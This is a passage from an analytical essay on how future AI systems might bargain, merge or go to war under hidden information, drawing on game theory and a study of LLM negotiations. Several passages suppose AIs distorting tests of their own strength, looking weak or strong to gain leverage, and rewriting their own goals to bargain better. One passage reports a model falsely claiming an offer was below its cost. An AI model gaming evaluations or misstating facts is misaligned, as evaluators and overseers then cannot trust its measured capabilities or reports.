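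1. If B never offered proof, A would give it 0.6, the average. A B with a chance of 0.8 does better by proving it.
2. A silent B must then have a chance of 0.4 or 0.6, so A gives it 0.5. A B with a chance of 0.6 now does better by proving it.
3. Only a B with a chance of 0.4 has nothing to gain from proof, so its silence reveals its weakness.

A ends up knowing B's strength in every case, and there is no war. Clifton describes the same process among AIs. The strongest reveal their strength because weaker rivals then give in without a fight, then the next strongest do the same, and so on.

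Unravelling requires claims that others can easily check. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague for a patient to verify. "I would win a war" is also too vague unless B can break it down into facts that A can test. Proof may also take a lot of resources, and it may reveal a weak point that A could then attack.

Silence can also be ambiguous. The argument assumes that everyone knows B could prove its strength if it had any. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* finds that unravelling stops working when audiences are unsure what the speaker knows. Suppose that in the example with two types, B is equally likely to be strong or weak, and half of the strong Bs cannot prove their strength, perhaps because they have never measured it. If the other strong Bs prove theirs, a third of the silent Bs are strong. A offers 0.3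 to a silent B, and war happens a quarter of the time, half as often as when no B can prove its strength.

### When proof gains nothing

Even free and perfect proof may not prevent war. In the three-step example, the strong benefited from proof because they received part of the surplus. But if A makes a single final offer, it will give a B that has proved its strength exactly 0.7, which is no more than B expects from war. Strong B is therefore indifferent between proving its strength and staying silent. If it stays silent and A offers 0.3, war still happens half the time when B is equally likely to be strong or weak. If giving proof has even a small downside, strong B prefers silence.

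Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, study this situation in general. Their main case is a buyer who can prove how much she values a product before the seller sets a price. If she proves that it is worth 50 to her, the seller charges 50 and she gains nothing. The classic unravelling argument needs some type in every group to strictly prefer exposure to staying in the group, and here none does. Ali and colleagues show that many outcomes are then possible, including full disclosure, partial disclosure and complete silence. Disclosure can come arbitrarily close to any result the parties could reach if the buyer had committed in advance to a rule for what the seller would learn.

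Their theorem requires a continuous range of types, or many types that are each unlikely, and they give a two-type example in which it fails. The theorem therefore does not cover the case where B is either strong or weak, but the silent outcome in that case can be checked directly, as above.

They also find that the result survives if the buyer sometimes gets to name the price. This doesn't carry over to strength, because A's prospects in a war depend on B's strength, while a seller's alternative to a sale doesn't depend on the buyer's valuation. If B made the final offer and had proved that it was strong, it could keep 0.9, because A would expect only 0.1 from fighting. A strong AI therefore has a reason to prove its strength if it expects some say over the terms, but little reason if its rival dictates them.

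A would gain by promising B a reward for proving its strength. If A offered 0.71 to a B that proved it was strong and 0.3 to any other, a strong B would provide the proof. If B were equally likely to be strong or weak, A would then expect 0.495 instead of 0.4. But once A had seen the proof, it would rather offer 0.7, so B needs a reason to believe that A will keep its promise.

### Whether AIs would know each other's strength better than states do

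States sometimes misjudge each other badly. Before the war of 1904, Fearon writes, Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew more about the quality of its own army. Sharing this knowledge would not have helped, because Russia would have had no reason to believe claims about the army's quality, and revealing the plan of attack might have ruined it.

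But Fearon doubted that hidden strength is a common cause of war. If it were, leaders would often take a rival's stubbornness as a sign that the rival was stronger than they had thought. He knew of no clear case, although leaders often revised their views of a rival's willingness to fight. He suggested that leaders' limited ability to work through complicated military evidence may explain more of their disagreements about strength.

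Advanced AIs might have fewer such limits. Fearon relies on a principle from Harsanyi that rational agents with the same information should hold the same beliefs. If AIs fit this description, they could pool their evidence and arrive at one estimate. But they may not fit it, since the principle excludes the kind of disagreement in Dai's example of the safe, where the two AIs started from different priors. AIs could also simulate a war and use the result as a forecast, or inspect copies of each other, as Clifton suggests, whereas states cannot do that with their armies or leaders.

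Goldstein gives reasons for expecting the opposite in a war between AIs and humanity. He notes that nobody knows how well weapons made for human bodies would work on machines, that AIs decide much faster than people, that the two sides may analyse evidence differently, and that many people will dismiss the possibility that AIs are agents at all. Some of these reasons would matter less between two AIs, since AIs with similar designs would not have these differences. Two AIs with very different designs might still disagree about what their evidence meant.

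Goldstein's other reasons apply equally to two AIs. They would have no earlier wars of this kind to learn from. They might fight over information and control of networks, where there is little experience to go by. Neural networks are hard to interpret and can behave unexpectedly in situations unlike those their developers tested. He also thinks bluffing may have more effect than usual when everyone is already so uncertain.

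Ordinary tests of AI systems can mislead even when the tester and the system are not in conflict. Goldstein notes that a good score on a multiple-choice test can create an illusion of understanding, and that several papers have found systematic flaws in how researchers design such tests.

A rival AI might have better testing methods than today's testers, but a model would have a strong motive to distort the test if it knew that its score would decide its share of a merger.

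An AI could distort a test of its strength in either direction. An AI that expects to bargain gains by looking strong, while one that expects to fight may gain by looking weak, so that its rival prepares less or is taken by surprise. Fearon found both motives among states. An observer who knows that an AI might be doing either cannot correct its score just by raising or lowering it.

Clifton adds that better tests might not be enough. In the far future, a complex AI civilisation's willingness to fight may depend on so many factors that only computationally demanding simulations of its behaviour could reveal it. It may also be hard to verify that the civilisation has disclosed its real information. He also warns that small improvements in the ability to disclose could make conflict worse, even if perfect disclosure would prevent it.

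The example with two types shows how this can happen. Suppose that A starts out 75 per cent sure that B is strong. It offers 0.7 and there is no war. Now suppose that A gets a test that detects two out of three strong Bs and never identifies a weak B as strong. Half the time, the test detects a strong B and A offers 0.7. The other half of the time, the chance that B is strong falls to 50 per cent, so A offers 0.3 and war follows in half of those cases. The test raises the chance of war from 0 to 25 per cent, but A still prefers to have it because its expected payoff rises from 0.3 to 0.35.

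### What a wrong guess does to a merger

In a merger, A offers B a share of what the merged agent will achieve for its parents' goals. If A overestimates B's strength, the two merge on terms that are too generous to B. A weak B that A mistakes for a strong one gets 0.7, although it would have accepted 0.3, and A gets 0.3, which is less than the 0.5 it could have expected from war. The merger avoids the losses of war, but A has shut down and cannot ask for better terms later, so it has a reason to put more resources into measuring B's strength before a merger than before an ordinary treaty.

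If A underestimates B, B rejects the offer. When the alternative to merging is wary rivalry rather than war, a rejection does less damage but is more likely. If the parties stood to gain only 0.1 from merging instead of 0.2, for example, A would make the low offer whenever it thought the probability that B was strong was below 0.8.

If B refuses, A can make another offer while the rivalry continues, which encourages a weak B to refuse as well as a strong one. Suppose the shares are yearly incomes, B gets 0.3 a year without a deal if it is weak and 0.7 if it is strong, and B values a unit next year at 95 per cent of a unit now. If a weak B expects A to respond to any refusal by offering 0.7 the next year, it will reject any first offer below 0.68. A can then save almost nothing by starting low, and may still lose a year of the merger's benefits if B is strong. A would do better if B believed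 the first offer was final.

The third possibility is outright conflict, which can serve a purpose beyond the immediate dispute. Fearon notes that a rising state may seek a war to show that it is stronger than others realise, and that a small state may fight a war it expects to lose so that others will find it hard to subdue. An AI that expects to bargain with several rivals in turn has similar motives. A's low offer leaves a weak B no better off than war would, so B loses nothing by refusing, and the refusal might persuade its next rival, C, that it is strong. But if weak Bs refuse for this reason, A's low offer leads to war with both types, and C learns nothing from the refusal because both types refuse.

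## Hidden values and the impossibility of guaranteed efficient agreement

In the examples of hidden strength, A made a single final offer and risked a war to get better terms. A fairer procedure might do better, such as one in which both sides report what they need and a neutral program works out the terms. But *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves that if each side has a secret about how much a deal is worth to it, then under fairly general conditions no voluntary procedure can ensure that the two agree whenever agreement would benefit both.

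### The theorem

Their setting is a sale. A seller owns one indivisible object, and the efficient result is that the buyer gets it whenever it is worth more to the buyer than to the seller. The theorem has five conditions:

- Each side knows its own value, but sees the other's as a random draw from some range. The draws are independent, so neither side's value is a clue to the other's.
- Any value within a range is possible, and the two ranges overlap, so nobody can be sure beforehand that a sale is worthwhile.
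- Both sides value money in proportion to its amount and care only about averages.
- Participation is voluntary. Whatever its value turns out to be, each side must expect to do at least as well by taking part as by walking away.
- No outsider adds money.

The proof begins by reducing all bargaining procedures to one kind. Any procedure, however many rounds of offers and bluffs it has, can be replaced by a program that takes each side's reported value, works out how that side would have bargained, and carries out the result. If a party could gain by lying to the program, it could also have gained by bargaining differently in the original procedure. So whatever rational parties can achieve by bargaining, they can also achieve with a program to which each does best to tell the truth, provided the other does too. Economists call such a program incentive compatible.

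The second step shows that traders will report their values honestly only if they gain enough by doing so. In the standard example, each side's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If trade is efficient, a buyer with value 0.60 gets the object whenever the seller's value is below 0.60, which happens 60 per cent of the time. If that buyer claimed a value of 0.59 instead, it would get the object with probability 0.59, on the terms meant for a 0.59 buyer, and the object would be worth 0.01 more to it than to that buyer. An honest 0.60 buyer must therefore expect to gain at least 0.59 × 0.01 more than an honest 0.59 buyer, or it would lie.

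Adding up these small steps from 0 to v gives a buyer with value v an expected gain of at least v²/2. For a value of 0.6 that is 0.18, and the average over all buyers is 1/6. By the same reasoning, sellers must also gain at least 1/6 on average. The two sides together must therefore receive at least 1/3, but efficient trade creates only 1/6 on average, counting cases where no sale is worthwhile as zero. An outsider would have to supply at least the missing 1/6.

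For other ranges, the smallest sufficient subsidy is

∫ F_S(t) · (1 − F_B(t)) dt

where F_S(t) is the probability that the seller's value is below t, 1 − F_B(t) is the probability that the buyer's value is above t, and t runs from the buyer's lowest possible value to the seller's highest. If the ranges overlap, this is always more than zero.

### The best that a voluntary procedure can do

Without a subsidy, the parties have to give up some worthwhile trades. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that in the standard example, whatever the procedure, the buyer's value must exceed the seller's by at least 1/2 on average when they trade. Over all worthwhile trades, the average difference is only 1/3. The best procedure therefore drops the trades with the smallest gains, and the object changes hands only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4.

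| Procedure | When they trade | Chance of trade | Average gain | Part of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient, with a subsidy of 1/6 | Buyer's value is higher | 50% | 0.167 | All |
| Best voluntary procedure | Buyer's value is higher by at least 1/4 | 28% | 0.141 | 27/32, or 84% |
| Fixed price of 0.5 | Seller's value is below 0.5 and buyer's is above | 25% | 0.125 | 75% |
| Broker who maximises its own profit | Buyer's value is higher by at least 1/2 | 12.5% | 0.083 | 50% |

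Under the best procedure, the parties miss 44 per cent of worthwhile trades but lose only 16 per cent of the value. A fixed price does nearly as well and gives neither party a reason to lie. If a broker controls the channel and wants to profit from it, much more of the value is lost, and the broker keeps half of what remains. An intermediary between two AIs that cannot see each other's values would have the same incentive.

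A simple game is enough to reach the best result. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied a game in which both sides name a price simultaneously and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. They found an equilibrium in which the seller asks for two thirds of its value plus 1/4 and the buyer offers two thirds of its value plus 1/12. In this equilibrium, they trade exactly when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4.

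### From a sale to a merger

Suppose that A and B could build a successor worth 1, which they can divide in any proportion. Independence is worth a to A and b to B. Each AI knows only its own value, and both values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Merging is worthwhile when a + b is less than 1. This is equivalent to the sale, because A gives up its independence for a share of the successor, and B would let A have at most 1 − b.

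If each AI submits a demand and they split whatever is left, each does best to demand two thirds of what its independence is worth, plus 1/4. When independence is worth 0.3 to each, both demand 0.45 and they merge. When it is worth 0.4 to each, both demand about 0.52. The demands then add up to more than 1, the value of the merged system, so they stay apart although a merger would have created 0.2. Neither would gain by being honest on its own. If A's independence is worth 0.4 and it demands 0.4, it expects to gain 0.046 from the talks, compared with 0.061 if it demands 0.52.

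How well the theorem applies to AIs depends mostly on whether the ranges overlap, meaning whether the AIs doubt that merging is worthwhile at all. If independence were worth at most 0.5 to either AI, both would accept an equal division whatever their private information, and every merger would go ahead. The same is true when the odds of winning a war are known and only the costs of fighting are secret. If A would win with probability p, war is worth at most p to A and 1 − p to B, so every type would accept Alexander's rule of dividing in proportion to the chance of victory. In Fearon's model with hidden costs, the risk of war arose because A could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and a better procedure would have removed it.

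The theorem fully applies only if some AIs would be right to refuse every share their partner could give without losing from the merger. An AI might, for example, place a high value on continuing to exist with its goals unmixed, or think that any successor would probably be flawed. An AI's rivals would find it hard to rule out such attitudes, and every AI would have a reason to claim to have them.

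Secrets about strength fit the theorem less well than secrets about goals, because B's strength also affects what A could get by fighting.

Merging AIs also have no money. A share of the successor can replace it if an AI achieves its goals in proportion to the resources it gets. For AIs with all-or-nothing goals, like Dai's paperclip and staple AIs, the probability of winning the draw can replace money, since an AI that maximises expected utility values each extra percentage point equally.

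Finally, the theorem requires that the ranges of possible values have no gaps. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the object is worth either 1 or 4 to the seller and either 0 or 3 to the buyer. A fixed price of 2 then produces every worthwhile trade. If the values in between have even a small probability, no procedure is perfectly efficient, but the fixed price still captures almost all the gains from trade. Some loss is unavoidable under the theorem's conditions, and its size depends on how uncertain the parties are.

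### Misdescribing goals

Two AIs that have agreed to merge still have to tell the successor what they want, which gives them another chance to lie. Suppose they have agreed on equal weights and are dividing two regions, north and south. Each AI spreads 100 points over the regions to show how much it values them, and the successor gives each region to the AI that reports more points for it. A's true values are 80 for the north and 20 for the south, and B's are 60 and 40. If both are honest, A gets the north, which it values at 80, and B gets the south, which it values at 40.

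If B knows A's values, it can claim to value the north at 81 and the south at 19. The successor then gives the north to B, which is worth 60 to B, and the south to A, which is worth 20 to A. The lie raises B's total by 20 points and lowers A's by 60. The result is also wasteful, because A could have had its 20 points from a quarter of the north, leaving B the rest of the north and all of the south, worth 85 to B.

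A can defend itself by exaggerating too. If both claim to care about almost nothing but the north, the successor can no longer tell which of them would make better use of the south. Inspection might expose a false report if the AIs can read each other's goals, though Ngo doubted that they could. But an AI that can rewrite itself could, before the talks begin, adopt goals that strengthen its bargaining position, and an inspector would then find nothing false in its report.

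### When everyone has a veto

Private information becomes a much greater obstacle to agreement when there are more parties. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's consent, where each agent privately knows how much it would gain or lose. If the agents' values are independent, the probability that they go ahead when doing so is efficient falls toward zero as their number grows. In one example, this happens even though everyone knows that going ahead is efficient.

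An example with two types shows why. Suppose that independence is worth 0.3 to a flexible AI and 0.9 to a stubborn one, that each AI is equally likely to be either, and that a merger of everyone yields 0.8 per AI. Two AIs can reach an efficient agreement. If a stubborn AI merges with a flexible one, the stubborn AI gets 0.9 and the flexible one gets 0.7, while two flexible AIs get 0.8 each. A flexible AI that poses as stubborn gets 0.9 if its partner is flexible. If its partner is stubborn, their demands exceed the 1.6 available, so they don't merge and it gets only 0.3. A flexible AI therefore expects 0.75 if it is honest and 0.6 if it lies.

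Among a thousand AIs, one false claim hardly affects whether the merger happens, so every flexible AI gains by claiming to be stubborn. To remove that incentive, the merger would have to give almost every AI 0.9, which adds up to more than the merger yields.

| Number of AIs | Chance that merging is worthwhile | Chance of a merger under the best voluntary procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 75% |
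| 3 | 88% | 83% |
| 10 | 99% | 68% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 12% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | Less than one in a million |

As the group grows, the average value of independence settles near 0.6, so the merger becomes more clearly worthwhile, yet it also becomes less likely to happen. This obstacle is separate from the holdout problem, in which agents stay out because they hope to profit from a merger of the others. Here the merger requires everyone, and it fails only because the agents cannot learn who really needs a larger share.

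Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, reached a similar conclusion without requiring all values to be independent. In their model, an agent may know a lot about its neighbours but have almost no private information about distant members of the group. They consider anonymous procedures, in which the result depends on how many agents report each value, not on which agents report it. As the group grows, the result stops depending on what anyone reports. Either almost nothing changes, or the group imposes the change on members who lose by it.

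Lehrer and Neeman offer American oil fields as a real case. A field is most productive when one operator runs it for all the owners, an arrangement called unitisation, which is closer to a merger than most commercial deals are. According to figures they cite, as many as 60 per cent of the fields in Oklahoma and 80 per cent of those in Texas were still not completely unitised in 1975, more than a century after drillers first found petroleum in the United States, although people generally agreed that unitisation was efficient. The case studies they draw on found that reform was slower where more people were involved and where costs and benefits were more uncertain. Other causes could also have played a part, and the owners were far less able to prove what they knew than AIs might be.

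Anonymity is a reasonable restriction for thousands of owners, since tracking how each relates to every other would be very laborious, though Lehrer and Neeman acknowledge that some readers may find it unjustified. The restriction would poorly describe five AIs that had studied one another closely.

Large numbers have the opposite effect on ordinary trade. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* lists many papers showing that trade becomes almost perfectly efficient as the number of buyers and sellers grows. A seller that exaggerates its value in a crowded market loses the sale to a competitor, so it has little reason to exaggerate. In a merger of everyone, no AI has a competitor, because no other AI can consent on its behalf.

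Hidden values affect the choice between trading and merging that Dai described. For two AIs, a merger may save enough to outweigh the occasional failure to agree. With a thousand AIs, trade is easier and a universal merger is harder, so hidden values favour trade. The AIs could still merge in small groups, which can agree more often, and then merge the groups. But the members of a growing bloc may lose bargaining power, and AIs that expect better terms in a later merger may refuse the early ones.

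### Relaxing the theorem's conditions

The parties might avoid the theorem's result by removing any one of its conditions. For example, they could remove the secrecy by disclosing their secrets only to an agent that the deal already binds. Removing other conditions would let them keep their secrets.

If the AIs' private information is correlated, each AI's report can be used to check the other's. Suppose that each AI is either flexible or stubborn, and that they are the same type 60 per cent of the time because their training was similar. Any AI that claims to be stubborn must also accept a bet in which it gains 0.8 if the other AI reports being stubborn and loses 1.2 if the other reports being flexible. If the other reports truthfully, a stubborn AI breaks even on average, because 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.4 × 1.2. A flexible AI that lies loses 0.4 on average, which is enough to cancel a gain of 0.4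 from the lie.

Lehrer and Neeman describe work, begun by Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean in the 1980s, showing that even the slightest correlation between the parties' types permits almost any rule. But the bets grow as the correlation weakens. If the AIs were of the same type only 51 per cent of the time, the same deterrent would require a bet of about 10 in each direction, ten times the value of the entire successor, and no party could pay it. Lehrer and Neeman also object that the bets work only if everyone knows exactly which beliefs go with which preferences. If two stubborn AIs held different views of their rival, a bet that was fair to one would be unfair to the other.

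Joint ownership also helps. Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed in 1987 that partners who own an asset in roughly equal shares can transfer it efficiently to whoever values it most. Suppose that two AIs own a facility and that its value to each is again anywhere from 0 to 1. If one AI's share is r, the procedure can pay for itself when

r × (1 − r) ≥ 1/6

which is true for any share between about 21 and 79 per cent. When one AI owns everything, the left side is 0 and the shortfall is 1/6, the same as in the sale. With equal shares there is 1/12 to spare.

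Equal partners do not know beforehand whether they will be buying or selling, so one that exaggerates the facility's value may end up paying too much, and one that understates it may end up selling for too little. They can make sealed bids, with the higher bidder buying out the other at a price midway between the bids. In equilibrium, each bids two thirds of the value it places on the facility, plus 1/6. Both partners distort their bids in the same way, so the one that values the facility more always gets it.

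For AIs, this would settle who should control assets they already hold jointly, such as a shared site. Each AI could still refuse to give up its independence. AIs that pooled everything they owned could later divide control of the pool efficiently, but they would first have to agree to create it.

A subsidy would have to come from someone who benefits. In the earlier example of a helpful pair, C gained 3 units a year from the merger of A and B, so C might contribute. With many outsiders, each would prefer that the others pay. In the standard example, a subsidy of 1/6 adds only 0.026 to the gains from the deal, and most of the subsidy goes to parties who would have agreed anyway. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* mentions a 1991 result by Preston McAfee in which a third party with no private information can make trade efficient by absorbing the difference between payments, provided that the gains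 are large to begin with.

### Signing before anyone knows its type

The remaining condition is that each side can refuse after it learns its own value. Myerson and Satterthwaite note that Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet had already found efficient procedures that need no subsidy, but some parties expect to lose under these procedures once they know their values.

In one such procedure, each of the two AIs reports what its independence is worth. If the reports add up to less than 1, the AIs merge and each gets half of the successor. Whether or not they merge, an AI that reports a value a also receives a × (1 − a)/2 from the other. This payment equals the benefit that the report brings the other AI on average, so the reporting AI takes the other's interests into account and does best by being honest. All worthwhile mergers take place, and before learning its own value, each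 AI expects to gain 1/12.

An AI that learns after signing that its independence is worth 1 will never merge, so it receives nothing and pays 1/12 on average. Any AI whose independence turns out to be worth more than about 0.59 expects to lose and would withdraw if it could. The procedure therefore works only if the AIs sign before they learn what their independence is worth and cannot back out afterward.

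Forethought makes a separate argument for signing early, based on the gains from sharing risk. Suppose that the United States and China each have an even chance of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead great enough to take control of all future resources. The winner would get 10,000 units and the loser 1. If each side cares about the order of magnitude of what it gets, it values this gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units. A deal that both sides prefer to the gamble therefore has to give each just over 100 units, which leaves 98 per cent of the total as surplus.

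The surplus falls to 60 per cent when one side's chance is 90 per cent, and to 9 per cent when it is 99 per cent. Waiting for news therefore reduces the surplus on average. If the parties expected to learn that one side had a 90 per cent chance, the surplus would drop from 98 to 60 per cent whichever side the news favoured. A side that is already ahead may still want to wait, because its position improves with delay, but Forethought argues that the weaker side could offer it enough of the surplus to persuade it to sign at once.

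Both arguments favour making an agreement while the parties are still ignorant, but for different reasons. In Forethought's example, neither side has a secret and both want insurance. In the merger example, the AIs don't mind risk, and signing early prevents each from exploiting a secret it has yet to learn. AIs that disliked risk and would later acquire secrets could get both benefits from an early deal.

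An AI that already exists may know its own values, and then it is too late for it to sign an agreement before learning them. The signatories might have to be developers or governments that act before they have trained the systems, or AIs that do not yet know what they will want after improving themselves. Forethought worries mainly that people would commit themselves before they were wise enough to do so, and compares them to children, whom the law does not allow to sign long-term employment contracts. It proposes safeguards such as fixed terms, a cap on how much of their future resources people may commit, and a clause under which a later AI model could void a deal that was ill-judged from the start.

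Some of these safeguards would make the theorem apply again. If a party can leave once it learns that the deal is bad for it, participation becomes voluntary at the stage where that prevents guaranteed efficiency. Forethought distinguishes mistakes that the parties could have recognised at the time from regret about how things turned out. An arbitrator would have to make the same distinction while every losing party had a motive to present its regret as a mistake. Fixed terms only postpone the problem, because each side will know its own value by the renewal date.

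### Bargaining between language models

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models in almost the same situation as the theorem. One copy of a model, as seller, bargained over a single good with another copy, as buyer. Both were told that the seller's cost and the buyer's value were independent draws from between 20 and 100, and that each should maximise its own gain. In one condition, each agent knew only its own figure. In another, called coarse information, it also learned whether a mutually beneficial price existed. Under full information, it knew both figures. The talks lasted two, four or six messages, and the last message could only accept or reject.

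With values spread over 80 units, the best voluntary procedure would produce a trade only if the buyer's value exceeded the seller's cost by at least 20. In a published conversation between two models, a smaller gain was lost. The seller, Claude Sonnet 5, had a cost of 22.4, and the buyer, GPT-5.1, had a value of 26.6. The buyer offered 23.3, then 25, then 26. The seller replied each time that the offer was below its cost, although it had noted in its private reasoning that 25 would give it a profit of 2.6. The buyer privately concluded that the seller's cost was probably above 25. The seller rejected 26 in the last message, and neither got anything.

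The theorem leads one to expect this kind of exaggeration, but not the final refusal, since no further offer could follow and the seller would have earned 3.6 by accepting. Erdogan and colleagues warn that the example does not establish an intention to deceive or that the false claim caused the failure.

Removing the secrecy did not reliably solve the problem. The study compares full with coarse information in 30 negotiations per model at each message limit, all over goods worth trading. It scores each agreement from 0 to 1, where 1 means an equal split of the gain. With four messages, GPT-5.1 reached agreement in 93 per cent of negotiations under full information, up from 70 per cent under coarse information, but the average score of its agreements fell from 0.84 to 0.24. A 70–30 split would score 0.84 and a split of about 94–6 would score 0.24. With six messages and failed talks counted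 as 0, seven of the ten models did better under full information and three did worse.

When the gain from trade was at most 15, full information raised the score of every pair of different models by between 8 and 78 points out of 100. This fits the theory, which suggests that a voluntary procedure would lose these deals first when values are secret. The comparison is not an exact test, because coarse information already revealed that a deal was possible.

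In a second setting, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one sealed price. For nine of the ten models, total gains were lower when agents knew everyone's figures than when they knew only how the others ranked. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 95 to 64 per cent of the possible gains. Once agents knew how much the other side could give up, sellers of every model asked for more above their costs, and almost all the buyers offered less. The prices still matched the right buyers with the right sellers, but many pairs failed to trade because the buyer's bid was below the seller's price.

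A third setting resembles the problem of combining goals. Two agents exchanged several kinds of resource that they valued differently. With two resources, some models did best when they knew only the order of the other agent's preferences, because knowing exact values led them to make counteroffers that increased their own gain but reduced the combined gain. With ten resources, good exchanges were harder to find, and exact values helped nine of the ten models achieve more. AIs with complicated goals may therefore need to know more about each other than AIs dividing a single prize.

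The researchers also tried a mediator, a third copy of the model told to maximise the total gain. It proposed an exchange, which each agent could privately accept or refuse. When the mediator knew everyone's exact values, the results were close to the best possible. When the agents negotiated directly, by contrast, they did better with less information. This supports the idea of a neutral program that works out the terms. But the researchers gave the mediator the true values, and Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that obtaining these from parties with a reason to lie means losing some of the possible gain.

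The models used low reasoning effort in small, invented markets, and some made obvious errors. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a loss-making price in about 9 per cent of the single-good talks in which it knew only its own figure. More capable systems with more at stake would presumably avoid such errors, but they might also exaggerate more skilfully.

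## Disclosing secrets only to agents bound by the deal

Private information prevents agreements because a party can lie about its secret or would be hurt by proving the truth. An AI might avoid both problems by letting a rival inspect it only after the rival has bound itself not to exploit what it sees. This is the main reply to the objections based on hidden strength and hidden values. The idea grew out of work on computer programs that read each other's code before they act.

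### Programs that read each other

A computer program is both a list of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, used this fact to make cooperation possible in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. According to van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, the idea goes back to a 1988 article by Howard.

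In Tennenholtz's example, two programmers decide whether to open their private disk space to public use. Suppose each gets 3 if both open it and 1 if neither does. If only one opens it, that programmer gets 0 and the other gets 4. If the programmers choose directly, both will keep their space closed.

Now suppose each programmer submits a program to a shared computer, and the programs can read each other's code. One such program opens its disk space if the other program is identical to it and otherwise keeps the space closed. If both programmers submit it, each gets 3. A programmer who submits anything else gets at most 1, because the other program then keeps its space closed. Neither gains by switching, so the two programs form a program equilibrium.

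Tennenholtz proved a much more general result. Programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives every player at least its threat point, which is the most it can get when all the others try to hold its payoff down. Economists have similar results, called folk theorems, for players who meet repeatedly and can punish each other later. Programs that read each other need to meet only once, which suits a merger.

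Such programs could also stop an agent from holding out. In the earlier example of a helpful pair, C got 9 by staying outside while A and B merged, and 8 from a merger of all three. If A and B each submit a program that merges only when all three programs are identical, C gets 6 by submitting anything else, so it submits the same program and joins. A and B could not make this threat credible by announcing it alone. But a program equilibrium ensures only that no player gains by changing its program while the others keep theirs. In the example of a hostile pair, A and B could agree to submit a different program and take 17 between them, leaving C with 3.

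Programs that demand an exact copy are also fragile, since one extra space in the code would prevent cooperation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle". AIs from different developers would never have identical code.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that responds to the other program's behaviour instead. With a small probability, say 1 per cent, it cooperates unconditionally. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would treat it and does the same. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another until one reaches the 1 per cent case and cooperates. Each simulation above copies that choice, up to the real decision, so both programs cooperate. Against a program that never cooperates, it cooperates only 1 per cent of the time.

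Another approach uses mathematical proof. Critch and colleagues studied a program that cooperates only if it finds a proof, below a set length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. They proved that two copies of this program cooperate if the length limit is high enough, even though each copy's choice depends on the other's. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, have since put this theory into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

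### Strength that comes with a weak point

In all of these games, the players have no secrets apart from their programs. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) added private information, using a war example adapted from the political scientists Slantchev and Tarar. The example fits the earlier dispute, in which A makes a single final offer to B, who is either weak, with a 0.4 chance of winning a war, or strong, with a 0.8 chance. The prize is again worth 1, and war would cost each side 0.1.

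B now also has a weak point in one of two places. A can launch a sneak attack on either place, whether or not there is a war. Suppose that attacking the right place gains A 0.1 and costs B 0.2, and attacking the wrong place costs A 0.15. If A had to guess, it would lose 0.025 on average, so it would not attack. B can prove its strength only by letting in inspectors, who will also find the weak point.

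A strong B that lets the inspectors in gets an offer of 0.7 and accepts it. A then attacks the weak point, which leaves B with 0.5. B can get 0.7 by refusing inspection and fighting, so it refuses. When B is equally likely to be weak or strong, A offers 0.3 and war follows half the time, just as if B had no way to prove its strength.

Unravelling, in which strong agents reveal their strength until silence implies weakness, also fails here. It relied on A sharing the savings from peace. Even if A did so, a strong B would receive 0.8 after inspection and then lose 0.2 to the sneak attack, leaving it with 0.6, which is less than it expects from war.

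DiGiovanni and Clifton worked through the example in an earlier version of the paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), and pointed out that unravelling would succeed if B could reveal its strength without revealing its weak point. They suspect that AIs may often be unable to separate the two. An AI that proves something by handing over its source code, or all the parameters of a neural network whose parts aren't cleanly separated, may also reveal much that a rival could exploit.

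### How the device works

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is for each side to act through a commitment device, which they treat as an abstract object and later implement as a program. In the example, it would work as follows:

1. A and B agree on a deal for each possible secret. Suppose that B will get 0.75 if it is strong and 0.35 if it is weak, and that A will not attack the weak point.
2. Once B knows its own type, each side submits a device without seeing the other's.
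3. Each device checks whether the other is the one that belongs to this deal.
4. If so, B's device discloses B's strength and weak point, and the two devices carry out the deal for that type.
5. If not, the device discloses nothing and punishes the other side as severely as it can. In this example, that means war.

| Arrangement | A, on average | Weak B | Strong B | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
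| B discloses nothing and A offers 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 50% |
| Strong B discloses and A attacks the weak point | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0% |
| Both use the device | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0% |

Nobody gains by submitting a different device. If B did, it would face a war worth 0.3 to it if it is weak and 0.7 if it is strong, in either case 0.05 less than the deal. If A did, it would have to fight a B of unknown strength and would expect 0.3 instead of 0.45.

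The punishment has to be automatic because, if B refused to take part, A would rather make it an ordinary offer than fight. An offer of 0.3 would not tempt B to refuse, since both types of B do better under the deal. But if A took a refusal as a sign of strength, it would offer 0.7, and a weak B would gain 0.35 by refusing.

### Why honesty no longer has to pay

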